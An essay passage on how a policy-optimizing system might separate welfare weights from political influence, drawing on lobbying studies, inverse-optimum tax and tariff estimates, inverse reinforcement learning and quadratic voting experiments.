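Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, concluded that campaign contributions mostly don't buy policy. They were answering a puzzle Gordon Tullock raised in 1972, which was that companies ought to spend far more if they could buy policies worth hundreds of millions of dollars for so little. The money comes mainly from individuals, and Ansolabehere and colleagues think they give for much the same reasons that people take part in politics in other ways. Giving rises with income, as spending on ordinary pleasures does, and it hadn't grown noticeably as a share of the economy in a century.

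A review of earlier research on whether contributions change legislators' votes found support in only one study out of four. Oil companies, for example, give to legislators who already favor the industry, often from places that produce oil, and who would vote for it anyway. Little connection between money and votes remained once the analysis accounted for the views of legislators and their constituents.

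Votes are a narrow measure of influence, though, and money may matter mostly when a vote is close. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* assumes that someone who buys votes will buy just enough to win. If so, bills should pass narrowly more often than they fail narrowly, and donations should jump at the threshold for passage. Two decades of votes in the House of Representatives showed a link between narrow passage and well-timed contributions. A study that averaged over all votes could easily miss this link.

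The broadest evidence for small effects concerns lobbying. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) took a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the federal government and followed them for four years. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the side with more lobbyists, more campaign donations and bigger budgets won only half the time. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

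Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this with Gilens and Page's finding that interest groups mattered a lot. I think "paradox" is too strong.

Gilens and Page counted the groups on each side, while Baumgartner's team compared how much money each side had. Many business groups can take part in a dispute without outspending their opponents.

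The richer side's winning only half the time is also weaker evidence against the influence of money than it seems. Suppose money raises that side's chance of winning by 20 points, but it spends heavily only when its chance would otherwise be 30 per cent. It would then win half of those fights, the same share as if money had no effect and the two sides were evenly matched. Rich groups may also have won their fights years ago, so that existing law already suits them and they win whenever it stays the same.

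### Small averages and large exceptions

Lobbying can have a tiny average effect even if it has very large effects on a few provisions. Suppose Congress considers 1,000 provisions, and lobbying makes no difference to 990 of them but raises the chance that each of the other ten passes by 50 percentage points. The average effect is half a percentage point. If each of the ten would move $200 million from the public to an industry, the lobbying has an expected value of $1 billion to those industries.

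Obscure provisions, such as a depreciation rule for pipelines, are a natural place to look for the influence of organized groups, because in Stigler's account the political process filters out weak preferences. This suggests that an optimizer should worry more about lobbying in obscure technical disputes than in highly publicized ones.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Waxman–Markey was about as prominent as a bill can be, yet the study of it found the largest effect of any covered here. Bertrand and colleagues found that donations and comments were more strongly associated on rules with many comments than on rules with few. Companies may try harder when more is at stake, and high-stakes issues also tend to attract attention.

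Studies of measures that reached Congress also leave out the ones that never did. Kang warns that lobbying may shape which policies legislators introduce, and that the presence of a powerful group may keep some off the agenda. This gap is a particular problem for an optimizer, which may well recommend something that no legislator has dared to propose, because the 0.05-point figure comes only from proposals that somebody thought worth introducing.

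Past averages may be a poor guide to new industries too. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers, who learn what to regulate only as AI spreads, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. By the time policymakers know which rules they need, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules. Early companies could also lobby for technical standards that shut out later rivals. Callander suggests giving a specific agency clear authority over AI in advance, or keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. The argument is theoretical, but it gives an optimizer a reason to consider how fast an opponent's power is growing as well as how large it is.

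### What it takes to prove capture

An industry that gets the policy it lobbied for hasn't necessarily captured the regulator, since it may have been right about the policy. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. They would require anyone alleging it to give an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

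Few of the studies above meet this standard. Meng and Rode come closest, because they estimate climate damage and identify a fall in the bill's chances that companies spent money to bring about. But Carpenter and Moss define capture as consistent or repeated, and Meng and Rode studied only one bill. Goldberg and Maggi clearly define the public interest as free trade, but the simulated quota rule shows that their pattern could arise without anyone buying policy. Bertrand and colleagues document what companies did, and in some cases why. They don't show whether the final rules were worse for the public, and a rule that moved toward a company's comment might have improved.

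An optimizer can easily conclude that it has met the first requirement, because its objective already serves as an account of the public interest. If it treats that objective as beyond question, it will classify every defeat of its preferred policy as capture. Suppose the van owners' association gets the council to drop the diesel ban. The optimizer estimates that the city has lost a net benefit of €20 million, assuming the ban would have cost the owners €30 million. But if the ban would really have cost them €60 million, it would have left the city €10 million worse off, and the association would have prevented that loss while acting only in its own interest.

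## Inferring values from the policies that politics produces

An optimizer with uncertain welfare weights could look for better ones in existing law. Every tax and tariff helps some people at the expense of others, and somebody preferred it to the alternatives. If a country has protected its farmers for a century, its people may think farmers' losses should count for more than other people's.

Economists quantify this idea with the inverse-optimum method. The AI Economist study used it to infer how much weight American governments had put on health, but economists more often use it to compare the weight governments put on different groups of people.

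### From a transfer to a weight

Suppose a state taxes group B and gives the money to group A. The tax discourages some work and costs money to collect, so B loses more than A gains, and the gap widens as the tax rises. The first dollar to reach A costs B $1.05. By the time the state stops, the last dollar costs B $1.50. If the state stopped there because it had reached its own optimum, the last dollar was only just worth transferring:

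*w*<sub>A</sub> × $1 = *w*<sub>B</sub> × $1.50

Here *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the weights the state puts on a dollar held by each group, so it counts A's dollar 1.5 times as much as B's. A state with a ratio of 1.2 would have stopped when the cost reached $1.20, and one with a ratio of 2 would have kept going.

The calculation assumes that officials knew the cost. If they believed that the last dollar cost B only $1.20, their ratio was 1.2, and the gap between 1.2 and 1.5 reflects their mistake about the cost. The calculation also assumes that someone is still choosing to keep the tax. If the tax dates from a war eighty years ago and no parliament has reviewed it since, 1.5 may not describe anyone's current values.

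### Four Dutch election programmes

In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) applied the method to parties' election promises. Since 1986, CPB, a Dutch government agency, has calculated how each party's election programme would affect the budget and people's incomes. Parties submit detailed tax plans voluntarily, and politicians quote the results in debates. Parties take these plans seriously, since 92 per cent of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement had already appeared in election programmes.

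The study covered four parties in the 2002 election, from the Socialist Party on the left to the conservative-liberal VVD on the right. It used earnings data on 29,229 people and CPB's estimates of how people respond to taxes. The parties had access to the same estimates, which makes it less likely that the study mistook a party's mistaken belief for a value.

The calculation is simplest for people with very high incomes. A higher tax rate leads them to earn less, so the treasury gains less than it would if nobody changed their behaviour. At the optimum, the share of the expected revenue that actually arrives equals the weight on a euro in a high earner's hands, compared with a euro in the treasury. Ignoring some smaller effects, this gives

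*g* = 1 − *a* × *e* × *T* / (1 − *T*).

*T* is the tax on the last euro earned, *e* is the percentage by which earnings rise when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra euro, and *a* is larger when very high incomes are rarer.

For illustration, let *a* be 3, close to the Dutch figure, and let *T* be 60 per cent. The weight is then about −0.13 if *e* is 0.25, and 0.44 if *e* is 0.125. The same tax rate could therefore come from a government that puts a substantial value on a rich person's euro or from one that would give up revenue to make the rich poorer. A negative weight is a warning sign, because a lower rate would then both raise more revenue and leave the rich better off.

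Jacobs and colleagues found that the weights for the rich were close to zero, and slightly negative in their main estimates. The negative values disappeared when they assumed weaker responses to tax.

Their result for middle incomes is more robust. All four parties gave the poor more weight than the rich, and the left-wing parties favoured the poor more than the right-wing ones did. But every party gave middle incomes more weight than the working poor, whatever response to tax the researchers assumed. The weights implied by the existing tax system rose until about the 25th percentile of earnings and stayed level until about the 50th.

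This pattern comes mainly from the shape of the Dutch earnings distribution. To give money only to people at one income, a government has to lower the tax rate just below that income and raise it just above. In the lower part of the distribution, total earnings grow from one income level to the next, so the higher rate discourages more work than the lower rate encourages. Giving those people a euro therefore costs the government more than a euro, so if it is at its optimum, as the method assumes, it must value them highly. This effect strengthens until about the 25th percentile. Tax rates that rise with income also raise the weights, but much less. Jacobs and colleagues note that in a study of the United States, which has a smaller middle class, the weights fell steadily with income even though tax rates rose.

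The parties also stayed close to the existing system. By a measure based on how much the weights varied across incomes, the Labour Party and the VVD departed from it by 2 to 3 per cent, the Christian Democrats by 5 per cent and the Socialists by 14 per cent.

Jacobs and colleagues think politics is a more plausible explanation for the high weight on middle incomes than a real belief among Dutch voters that a euro matters most to people who earn them. Middle-income voters are numerous, parties expect to govern in coalitions, and vested interests can block reforms. Because a party's tax plan also serves to win votes, Jacobs and colleagues call their results political weights. Among other explanations, they consider that society may value work for its own sake. In that case, low taxes on the working poor may be a way to encourage work, and the method would understate how much the parties care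 about the working poor.

Reading the weights literally can lead to implausible conclusions. The Socialists planned to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, and their weights jump and then drop near that figure. A literal reading would imply that the party cared far more about families just below €90,000 than about families just above it. The party more likely chose €90,000 because it is a round number.

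### American tariffs

In *Why is Trade Not Free?* (2025), Adão, Becko and colleagues inferred weights from US tariffs in 2017. They assume only that no change in tariffs could help one American without hurting another, whereas *Protection for Sale* starts from a theory of how industries buy tariffs. They argue that in most of the leading theories, competition for votes or influence would lead to tariffs that meet this condition, so they don't have to decide which theory is right.

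Their formula, slightly rearranged, is

*t*<sub>g</sub> = Σ *β*<sub>n</sub> × *L*<sub>ng</sub> + other motives.

Here *t*<sub>g</sub> is the tariff on good *g*, *β*<sub>n</sub> is the weight on person *n*, and *L*<sub>ng</sub> is how much one more unit of imports would lower that person's real income compared with the average. The sum runs over everyone in the country. Other motives include pushing down the prices foreigners charge and limiting harms such as pollution. If imports of steel and toys would hurt their makers equally, but steel has the higher tariff, the formula implies a higher weight on steelmakers.

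Nobody can observe *L* directly for thousands of goods, so the researchers built a model of the American economy with 22 sectors in 50 states and Washington, D.C. They tested it by comparing predicted and actual changes in earnings during the trade war that began in 2018. The model passed, but the observed effects were imprecise enough that a moderately wrong model might have passed too. The researchers then estimated the weights from 71,689 combinations of product and exporting country.

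A dollar for someone in apparel, motor vehicles or metals counted as much as $2.38 for an average American. These three sectors employ 0.7 per cent of the workforce. Differences between states were much smaller, with a dollar in the most favoured state counting as much as $1.20 in the least favoured. Redistribution between sectors and states explained 31.6 per cent of the variation in tariffs, with sectors accounting for 28.9 percentage points and states for 2.7.

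The sums are large for some people. Among workers in sectors that export or compete with imports, those at the 99th percentile gained $2,814 a year from the redistributive part of the tariffs, and those at the 10th percentile lost $624.

The estimates held up fairly well when the researchers changed their assumptions. In 12 alternative versions, the correlation with the original weights was at least 0.81. One version accounted for state and local subsidies, which matter because a government that helped apparel makers entirely through subsidies might have no reason to protect them with tariffs. An economist who looked only at its tariffs would conclude that it valued everyone equally.

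Two other problems are harder to fix. The model counts all the value that a sector adds, including profits, as its workers' earnings, so the weight on apparel "workers" could be a weight on factory owners. The weights would also be misleading if governments set tariffs partly to change who holds power later. Adão and colleagues mention Acemoglu and Robinson's example of farmers who want a policy that keeps the farming sector large. A high weight on those farmers would combine the value of their current income with the value of keeping their votes in the future.

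### Why a political weight is not a welfare weight

Even a perfect estimate of a political weight leaves an optimizer with a basic problem. A group may do well out of policy because people think its gains matter or because it is good at getting its way. In the simplest case, the two multiply:

political weight = welfare weight × influence

In the two-group example, A's political weight is 1.5 relative to B's. The state's policy would be the same in each of three cases. Perhaps A's dollar should count 1.5 times as much as B's and the groups have equal influence. Perhaps the two dollars should count equally and A has 1.5 times the influence. Or perhaps A's dollar should count only 0.75 times as much and A has twice the influence, in which case an optimizer that used 1.5 as A's weight would favour the wrong group.

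Observing more policies of the same kind doesn't separate the two factors. If apparel makers have the same influence over every tariff, then 71,689 observations only make the estimate of the product of the two factors more precise. Bullock's simulated farmers show how misleading that product can be, because their high political weight came only from their influence.

The mathematics in Adão and colleagues has the same structure. Their weight on each person is the extra well-being that person gets from a dollar, multiplied by how much that person's well-being counts in the political process. The second factor could reflect moral concern, political power or both.

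They did look for signs of influence. Five sectors that spent heavily on trade lobbying had weights about 1.9 times as high as the rest, and this difference explained about a fifth of the variation in weights. This advantage is far larger than Goldberg and Maggi's estimates implied for organized industries, though the two studies examined different trade barriers. Yet motor vehicles, one of the three most favoured sectors, wasn't among the five.

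The connection with lobbying doesn't prove that lobbying caused the high weights. Companies with more at stake in the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying, and something similar may be true of tariffs. If apparel workers would suffer unusually badly from losing their jobs, that might lead to both more lobbying on their behalf and more sympathy for them. An optimizer that removed the whole difference of 1.9 as influence would then also remove some weight that reflects real need.

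Using political weights also tends to be circular. An optimizer that adopts them, with the same model and the same choice of policies, will recommend existing policy. If it applied the weights to a different subject, a group's influence over one policy would affect another. For example, apparel workers would get priority for hospital beds because their industry had won tariffs.

### The unbroken vase

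Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have a closely related problem. Many of them use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a goal that would explain someone's behavior. The program represents that goal as a reward function, which scores each outcome much as an optimizer's objective does.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that a program can learn about people's preferences before it has watched anyone act. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time, which is evidence that she has been avoiding it.

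Their algorithm takes a candidate reward function, simulates what Alice would have done in the past if she had held it, and calculates how probable the present state of the room would then be. It adjusts the reward function to maximize that probability. Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across the room, one of which goes through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten crossings, whereas it would almost certainly survive if she did.

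In small simulated rooms, the robot learned to walk around the vase, to pick apples after finding some in a basket, and to keep a toy train supplied with batteries. But when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot walked straight through it, because the vase would have survived there whether or not she cared about it.

Like the Dutch weights, the method favours the status quo. Shah and colleagues note that the inferred reward will probably rate the present state of the room as the best possible, which gives the robot a reason to do nothing. They dealt with this by adding the inferred reward to the one Alice specified, but the two often conflict because her instruction usually requires some change.

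A society's values are harder to infer than Alice's. Suppose she shares the room with Bob, who would like to sell the vase, but only Alice has the key to the cabinet where it stands. After ten years, the vase is still there. A program that models the household as one person would infer that the household values the vase, even though Bob would rather have the money. Similarly, if a law survives because one group can block its repeal, its survival doesn't show that the society as a whole values it.

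The underlying assumption is easier to see in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats the present state of the world as though a human had picked it from all possible states. That is reasonable for a tidy kitchen, but nobody picked the American tariff schedule as a whole, and many of the people who helped write it wanted something else.

Shah and colleagues suggested that future work could model several people with different goals. The program would separate what they all want, such as unbroken vases, from the tasks that each pursues. This might help an optimizer find shared values, but it wouldn't determine how to weigh Bob's wish to sell against Alice's wish to keep.

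The method also misses things that people value but did not bring about. People want oxygen in the air, yet it is there in spite of what they do, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they care about it. Likewise, if a city's air is clean only because the wind blows out to sea, its laws may contain no sign that residents value clean air.

### Values or obstacles

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead take the goal as known and use behaviour to infer the constraints. If people who want to cross a room quickly all take a detour, there is probably an obstacle on the direct route.

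Their model assumes that people usually choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(path) = *e*<sup>R(path)</sup> / *Z*

*R* is the path's reward, and *Z* is the sum of *e*<sup>R</sup> over the permitted paths, so the probabilities sum to 1. Forbidding some paths makes *Z* smaller and the remaining paths more probable. The algorithm finds the constraint that rules out the most likely paths without ruling out any that people took. It adds that constraint and repeats until another one would barely improve the fit.

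An optimizer could use this reasoning to detect political constraints. Suppose ten cities have considered a ban on old diesel vans and none has adopted it. The ban scores so well on the optimizer's welfare weights that a city free to choose would adopt it 70 per cent of the time. Ten such cities would then all refuse it only about six times in a million, so the obvious conclusion is that something is blocking the ban.

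But perhaps the cities give van owners' losses more weight than the optimizer does, and would each adopt the ban only 5 per cent of the time. Ten refusals would then happen about 60 per cent of the time, even with no political obstacle. The optimizer would have misclassified a disagreement about values as a political constraint.

So the same evidence can lead to opposite interpretations, because one method assumes the circumstances and infers values, while the other assumes the values and infers constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Algorithms for inferring constraints generally avoid this problem by assuming that the rewards are known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same assumption, along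 with a penalty that keeps the number of inferred constraints small.

Political constraints are also less rigid than an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry require that nobody in the data ever violates a constraint, so if even one city passed the ban, their algorithm could not infer that anything blocks the ban elsewhere. They hoped that later work would relax this requirement. Their definition doesn't distinguish between kinds of constraint. In one of their examples, a speed limit and a weak engine both count as constraints, although parliament could change only the speed limit.

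Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn values and constraints together. (This is a different Shah.) They simulated two kinds of walker on a six-by-six grid, one that likes grass and one that likes rocks, neither of which can enter water. Their algorithm took 20 unlabelled walks, sorted them by apparent preference, estimated what each kind of walker liked, and searched for squares that both kinds avoided.

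It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some dry squares that nobody had happened to visit. This mistake would be serious for a policy optimizer, because policies that no government has tried would look impossible to adopt.

Values are also much easier to infer in the grid than in politics. Each walker takes its own path, so the program has data on what the grass-lover does when left to itself. A city has one set of rules for vans, and both the owners and the families of asthmatic children live under it, so nobody can observe the separate policy that each group would have chosen.

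### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it by observing behaviour alone, however much data we have.

They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which is the goal, and a planner *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If *π* is what the person does in every possible situation, the observer has to find a pair for which

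*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Any behaviour can be explained by any goal if we assume a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions. Suppose a council keeps allowing diesel vans. It may want to protect van owners and be competent at doing so. It may want to harm them but be so incompetent that it always does the opposite of what it intends. Or it may have no particular goal and simply repeat last year's decision.

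Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second and third stories, silly as they sound, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The explanation "it wants nothing and does this anyway" takes very little more code than a description of the behaviour alone. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost no code, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. They also argue, though this is a conjecture, that a sensible account of human goals and biases would be much longer than either story.

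More observation can't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer also needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, which is why most would reject the story of the incompetent council.

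The proof does not require the agent to be a single person. For a society, the planner is the political system that turns people's values into law, including elections, committees and lobbies. For any set of values and any body of law, some political system would produce that law from those values. The problem is fairly mild if politics multiplies welfare weights by influence, because this at least specifies how politics distorts values.

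A society's planner is easier to observe than a brain's because much of it is public. Anyone can look up how many votes a bill needs and, in many countries, who gave money to whom. Deciding how to use this information still requires normative assumptions. Most people would call it influence if the van owners' association changed a councillor's mind with a donation, but not if it changed her mind with good evidence about repair costs, even though the resulting policy may be the same.

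Researchers can also assume a particular kind of distortion and estimate it together with the values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, did this for people with false beliefs and specific biases. A few actions were often not enough to identify one set of preferences, but the model could still list the explanations that people tend to offer. A political version could assume that influence follows the contest formula and estimate stakes and organizing costs together, though its welfare weights would be only as reliable as that formula.

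### Data that could separate welfare weights from influence

Scobee and Sastry's experiment with people suggests what to look for. They first used recordings of people crossing an empty floor to learn that the walkers mostly wanted a short route. Then they recorded 16 volunteers crossing with an obstacle in the way. Because they had already learned the goal, their algorithm could attribute the detours to the obstacle, which it located with only a few errors.

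Separating welfare weights from political influence would require a decision in which every group has the same influence. A panel of randomly chosen citizens comes closer to this than a legislature does. Suppose the legislature's taxes imply a weight of 1.5 on A's dollar relative to B's, while a panel deciding on the same taxes chooses rates that imply a weight of 1.1. If the panel removes differences in influence, the welfare weight is 1.1, and A's influence in the legislature is 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36 times B's.

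Changes in political rules are more common than panels but provide less information. If a country caps political donations and A's political weight falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while nobody's needs have changed, donations had been multiplying A's weight by 1.25. The remaining 1.2 may still include other influence, such as friendships with ministers. An optimizer would need policies from before and after the cap, because weights estimated under one set of institutions can't predict the effect of limiting contributions, as Adão and colleagues say of their own estimates.

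It would also help to find something that gives people influence without making them needier. Lobbying is a poor candidate because people lobby more when they have more to gain or lose. Living in a swing state is a better one, since presidential candidates have more reason to court voters there, but a dollar is probably worth about as much to a steelworker in Ohio as to one in Indiana. Adão and colleagues compared nine swing states with the rest and found that weights were only 0.03 higher in the swing states, on an average of about 1, which is too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Presidential elections therefore seem to have distorted the 2017 tariffs very little in favour of swing states, though lobbying may still have distorted them.

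The remaining approach is to measure need separately and divide the political weight by it. If other evidence puts A's welfare weight at 1.25, a political weight of 1.5 implies that A has 1.2 times B's influence. That evidence could come partly from incomes, because an extra dollar usually matters more to someone with less money. It could also come from asking people, although *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that they may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can affect their answers. Any error in the welfare weight causes an error in the estimate of influence. If A's members exaggerate their need and the true welfare weight is 1, A has 1.5 times B's influence, and the optimizer has counted part of that influence as need.

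## Measuring intensity directly, and how groups respond

People have little reason not to exaggerate their preferences if they give up nothing by doing so. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) point out that someone who would pay $10 for a park might as well say $100 if she doesn't expect to pay. A policy optimizer could reduce this problem by requiring people to give something up to register a stronger preference. If intensity could be measured this way, a blockade of the ring road would provide much less new information, though it might still stop the diesel ban.

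### Votes at a rising price

The simplest scheme would sell votes at a fixed price, but this gives too much power to whoever cares most. Suppose a vote costs €1 and raises the buyer's chance of winning by one percentage point. A woman who would gain €1,000 from a project gets €10 of expected benefit from each vote, so she buys many. A man who would lose €50 gets only 50 cents from each and buys none. Thirty people like him would lose €1,500 in total, but none would buy a vote and the project would go ahead.

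Under quadratic voting, *n* votes cost *n*² credits, which may be real money or an allowance that everyone receives. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5. Because the price of the next vote rises steadily, a voter who cares twice as much as her neighbour buys about twice as many votes.

In symbols, suppose a voter would gain *B* if her side won and thinks each vote adds *p* to its chance of winning. She chooses the number of votes *v* that maximizes

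*pBv* − *v*²,

which gives *v* = *pB* / 2. If everyone has the same *p*, votes are proportional to stakes.

This would help the 100 households that voted on turning their square into a car park. Let *p* be 0.01, and let people buy fractions of a vote. The 51 households that would gain €10 each buy 0.05 votes each, or 2.55 in total. The 49 that would lose €200 each buy one vote each, or 49 in total, so the plan fails. If those 49 would lose only €5 each, they buy about 1.2 votes in total and the plan passes. An ordinary vote gave the same result in both cases.

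Lalley and Weyl (2018) proved in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price works this way. If *n* votes cost *n*<sup>1.5</sup> credits, someone with twice another voter's stake buys four times as many votes. If they cost *n*³, she buys only about 1.4 times as many. As the exponent falls towards 1, the person who cares most decides everything, and as it rises without limit, everyone buys one vote.

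That proof assumes that all voters agree on *p*, but real voters won't agree exactly. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse an election in which each voter knows her own stake and the general distribution of stakes, but not anyone else's stake. They prove that the expected welfare loss shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. In equilibrium, when one side is well ahead, a voter with an extreme stake on the other side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone, but the chance that the electorate contains such a voter is roughly inversely proportional to its size.

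### Collusion and wealth

A quadratic vote on the diesel ban shows what can go wrong. Suppose people pay in euros and everyone thinks *p* is one in a million.

| Voters | Stake each | Votes each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 families | €2,000 | 0.001 | 25 for |
| 1,800 small van owners | €10,000 | 0.005 | 9 against |
| The delivery company | €12 million | 6 | 6 against |

The ban wins by 25 votes to 15, the same ratio as its €50 million of benefits to its €30 million of costs. Each family has bought its small share of the votes without joining a campaign, so the vote seems to avoid Olson's free-rider problem.

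It returns if one side can coordinate. The company spent €36 on its six votes. If it instead gave 36 cents to each of 100 employees, each could buy 0.6 votes. The company would get 60 votes for the same money, and the ban would lose by 69 to 25. Goodman and Porter (2020) show in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* that a group always gets the most votes for its money by spreading it equally among its members.

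Groups of equals gain from coordination too. If each of 100 people bought votes as though the whole group's stake were her own, the group would buy 100 times as many votes as its members would if they acted separately. Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that this advantage keeps growing with the size of the group. A secret ballot makes such deals harder to enforce, but Goodman and Porter note that postal and internet voting would let people prove they had kept to the deal.

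An association could also persuade its members that the vote was close. If all the opponents thought *p* was two in a million, they would buy 30 votes and defeat the ban without colluding. A family that buys its 0.001 votes expects to gain about a ten-thousandth of a cent, so anyone who cared only about that gain would not vote if it took even the slightest effort. People vote in ordinary elections for other reasons, such as a sense of duty, but a sense of duty wouldn't help them decide how many votes to buy.

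*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) uses approximations to examine collusion and other departures from the theory. Lalley and Weyl say this work rarely found more than a very small loss of welfare. That is reassuring for an electorate of strangers, but less so for a vote on vans, where one side already has a trade association that could coordinate its members' votes.

Using real money also favours the rich, as one of Posner and Weyl's examples shows. In 2008 Californians voted 52 per cent to 48 to ban same-sex marriage. Posner and Weyl supposed that the 8 per cent of voters who made up the ban's margin among heterosexuals would each have paid $6,000 to pass it. They supposed that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender voters, about 4 per cent of the total, would each have paid $20,000 to stop it. With *p* at one in a thousand, each voter in the first group buys three votes and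 each in the second buys ten, so the ban fails. But Posner and Weyl accept that it would have passed if gay and lesbian voters had been too few or too poor.

Giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across many issues removes the advantage of wealth. The credits then measure only how much an issue matters to a voter compared with the other issues. A van owner facing bankruptcy can spend all 100 of his credits on ten votes against the ban, and so can a contented retiree who has no strong views on anything else.

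### A test on Californian propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested two such systems with 647 Californians, using four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the 2016 ballot. Half the respondents used a version of storable votes, which let people save votes on issues they care little about and spend them on others. Each had one regular vote per proposition and one bonus vote. The other half used a simplified quadratic scheme in which they could cast four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2, so concentrating their votes reduced their total voting weight.

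Both systems gave the same four results as majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 at random from each group of respondents. They measured welfare using an earlier question that asked respondents to divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. On their scale, random decisions score 0 and the best possible decisions score 100.

| System | Electorates with a minority victory | Welfare score | Majority voting's score |
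|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | 35% | 85 | 71 |
| Quadratic votes | 30% | 98 | 94 |

These figures average over four assumptions about how people use their votes. The welfare gains were consistent but too small to distinguish statistically from zero. When the simulated voters kept the choices real respondents had made, welfare fell in 36 per cent of the electorates where quadratic voting produced a minority victory, and in 28 per cent of those where storable votes did.

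Respondents also concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heavy vote, although their own points implied that only 24 per cent should have. An optimizer that treated those votes as accurate measures of intensity would overestimate how much people cared about their favourite issue. But respondents also gained or lost nothing by stating their points accurately, so the study partly checks one statement of intensity against another.

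Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide how much each result is worth to each participant. In Casella, Gelman and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, participants didn't follow the theoretically optimal strategy, but they cast more votes when more was at stake. Their decisions were almost as efficient as the theory predicted.

### Survey answers and costly action

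An optimizer can use quadratic votes as survey data without letting them decide anything. The useful test is then whether the votes predict what people do when acting on an opinion requires them to give something up.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran this test on 3,551 Americans. They asked everyone about the same ten policies, including gun control and a $15 minimum wage, but randomly assigned each person one of three methods. Some people answered on an ordinary scale from strong opposition to strong support. Others used the same scale and then rated how important each issue was to them. The rest had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, under the quadratic rule.

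Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize they would give to a group campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

Quadratic votes predicted the donations better than the ordinary scale. They also did better on the later tasks, where the estimated relationship was at least twice as strong, though those samples were smaller. Adding the importance question improved the scale by at most half, and never by a statistically significant amount. Quadratic votes therefore seem to predict costly action better than an ordinary scale, but their advantage over a scale with an importance question is less certain, because the difference between the two wasn't significant on the later tasks.

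However, promising the whole prize to charity cost only about a dollar on average, because about one respondent in a hundred would win it. People who made that promise for gun control may not be willing to make a larger sacrifice, such as giving up a weekend.

Another result is closer to what an optimizer needs. Almost everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the ordinary scale, so the answers barely distinguished people who merely approved from those who would benefit. With quadratic votes, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. A similar pattern appeared for parental leave among people who had or planned to have young children. The votes therefore contained some information about who stood to gain, but not about how much.

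The method has drawbacks. Respondents watched a 90-second video explaining it, and Cavaillé and colleagues lost 10 per cent of the data, compared with 4 per cent for the other methods. Letting people skip the intensity question would help, but it also weakens the guarantees a voting rule can offer. In the model in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026), a rule without random choices can pick an option up to three times as bad for voters as the best one. Optional reporting doesn't improve that worst case, since everyone might decline to answer, but a rule that ignores the intensities people do report can still be much less efficient.

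### Offering a gamble

People can also reveal the intensity of their preferences through their choices, without votes or money. *Who Cares More?* (Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv, 2021) studies goods that everyone ranks in the same order but values differently, such as medical appointments. Because every patient would like to be seen sooner, all of them will say their case is urgent if the clinic asks.

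Suppose it instead offers each patient either a certain appointment in ten days or a coin toss between tomorrow and forty days. For an urgent patient, tomorrow might be worth 100, ten days 20 and forty days nothing. She expects 50 from the coin toss, so she takes it. For a patient who can wait, the values might be 100, 90 and 60. He expects 80 from the coin toss, so he prefers the certain 90, and neither patient gains by pretending to be the other.

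A council could use this idea to allocate temporary exemptions from the diesel ban, because it can give them to some owners and not others. The ban itself affects the air that everyone in the city breathes, so the council couldn't use the idea to decide on it.

### Letting AI ask the questions

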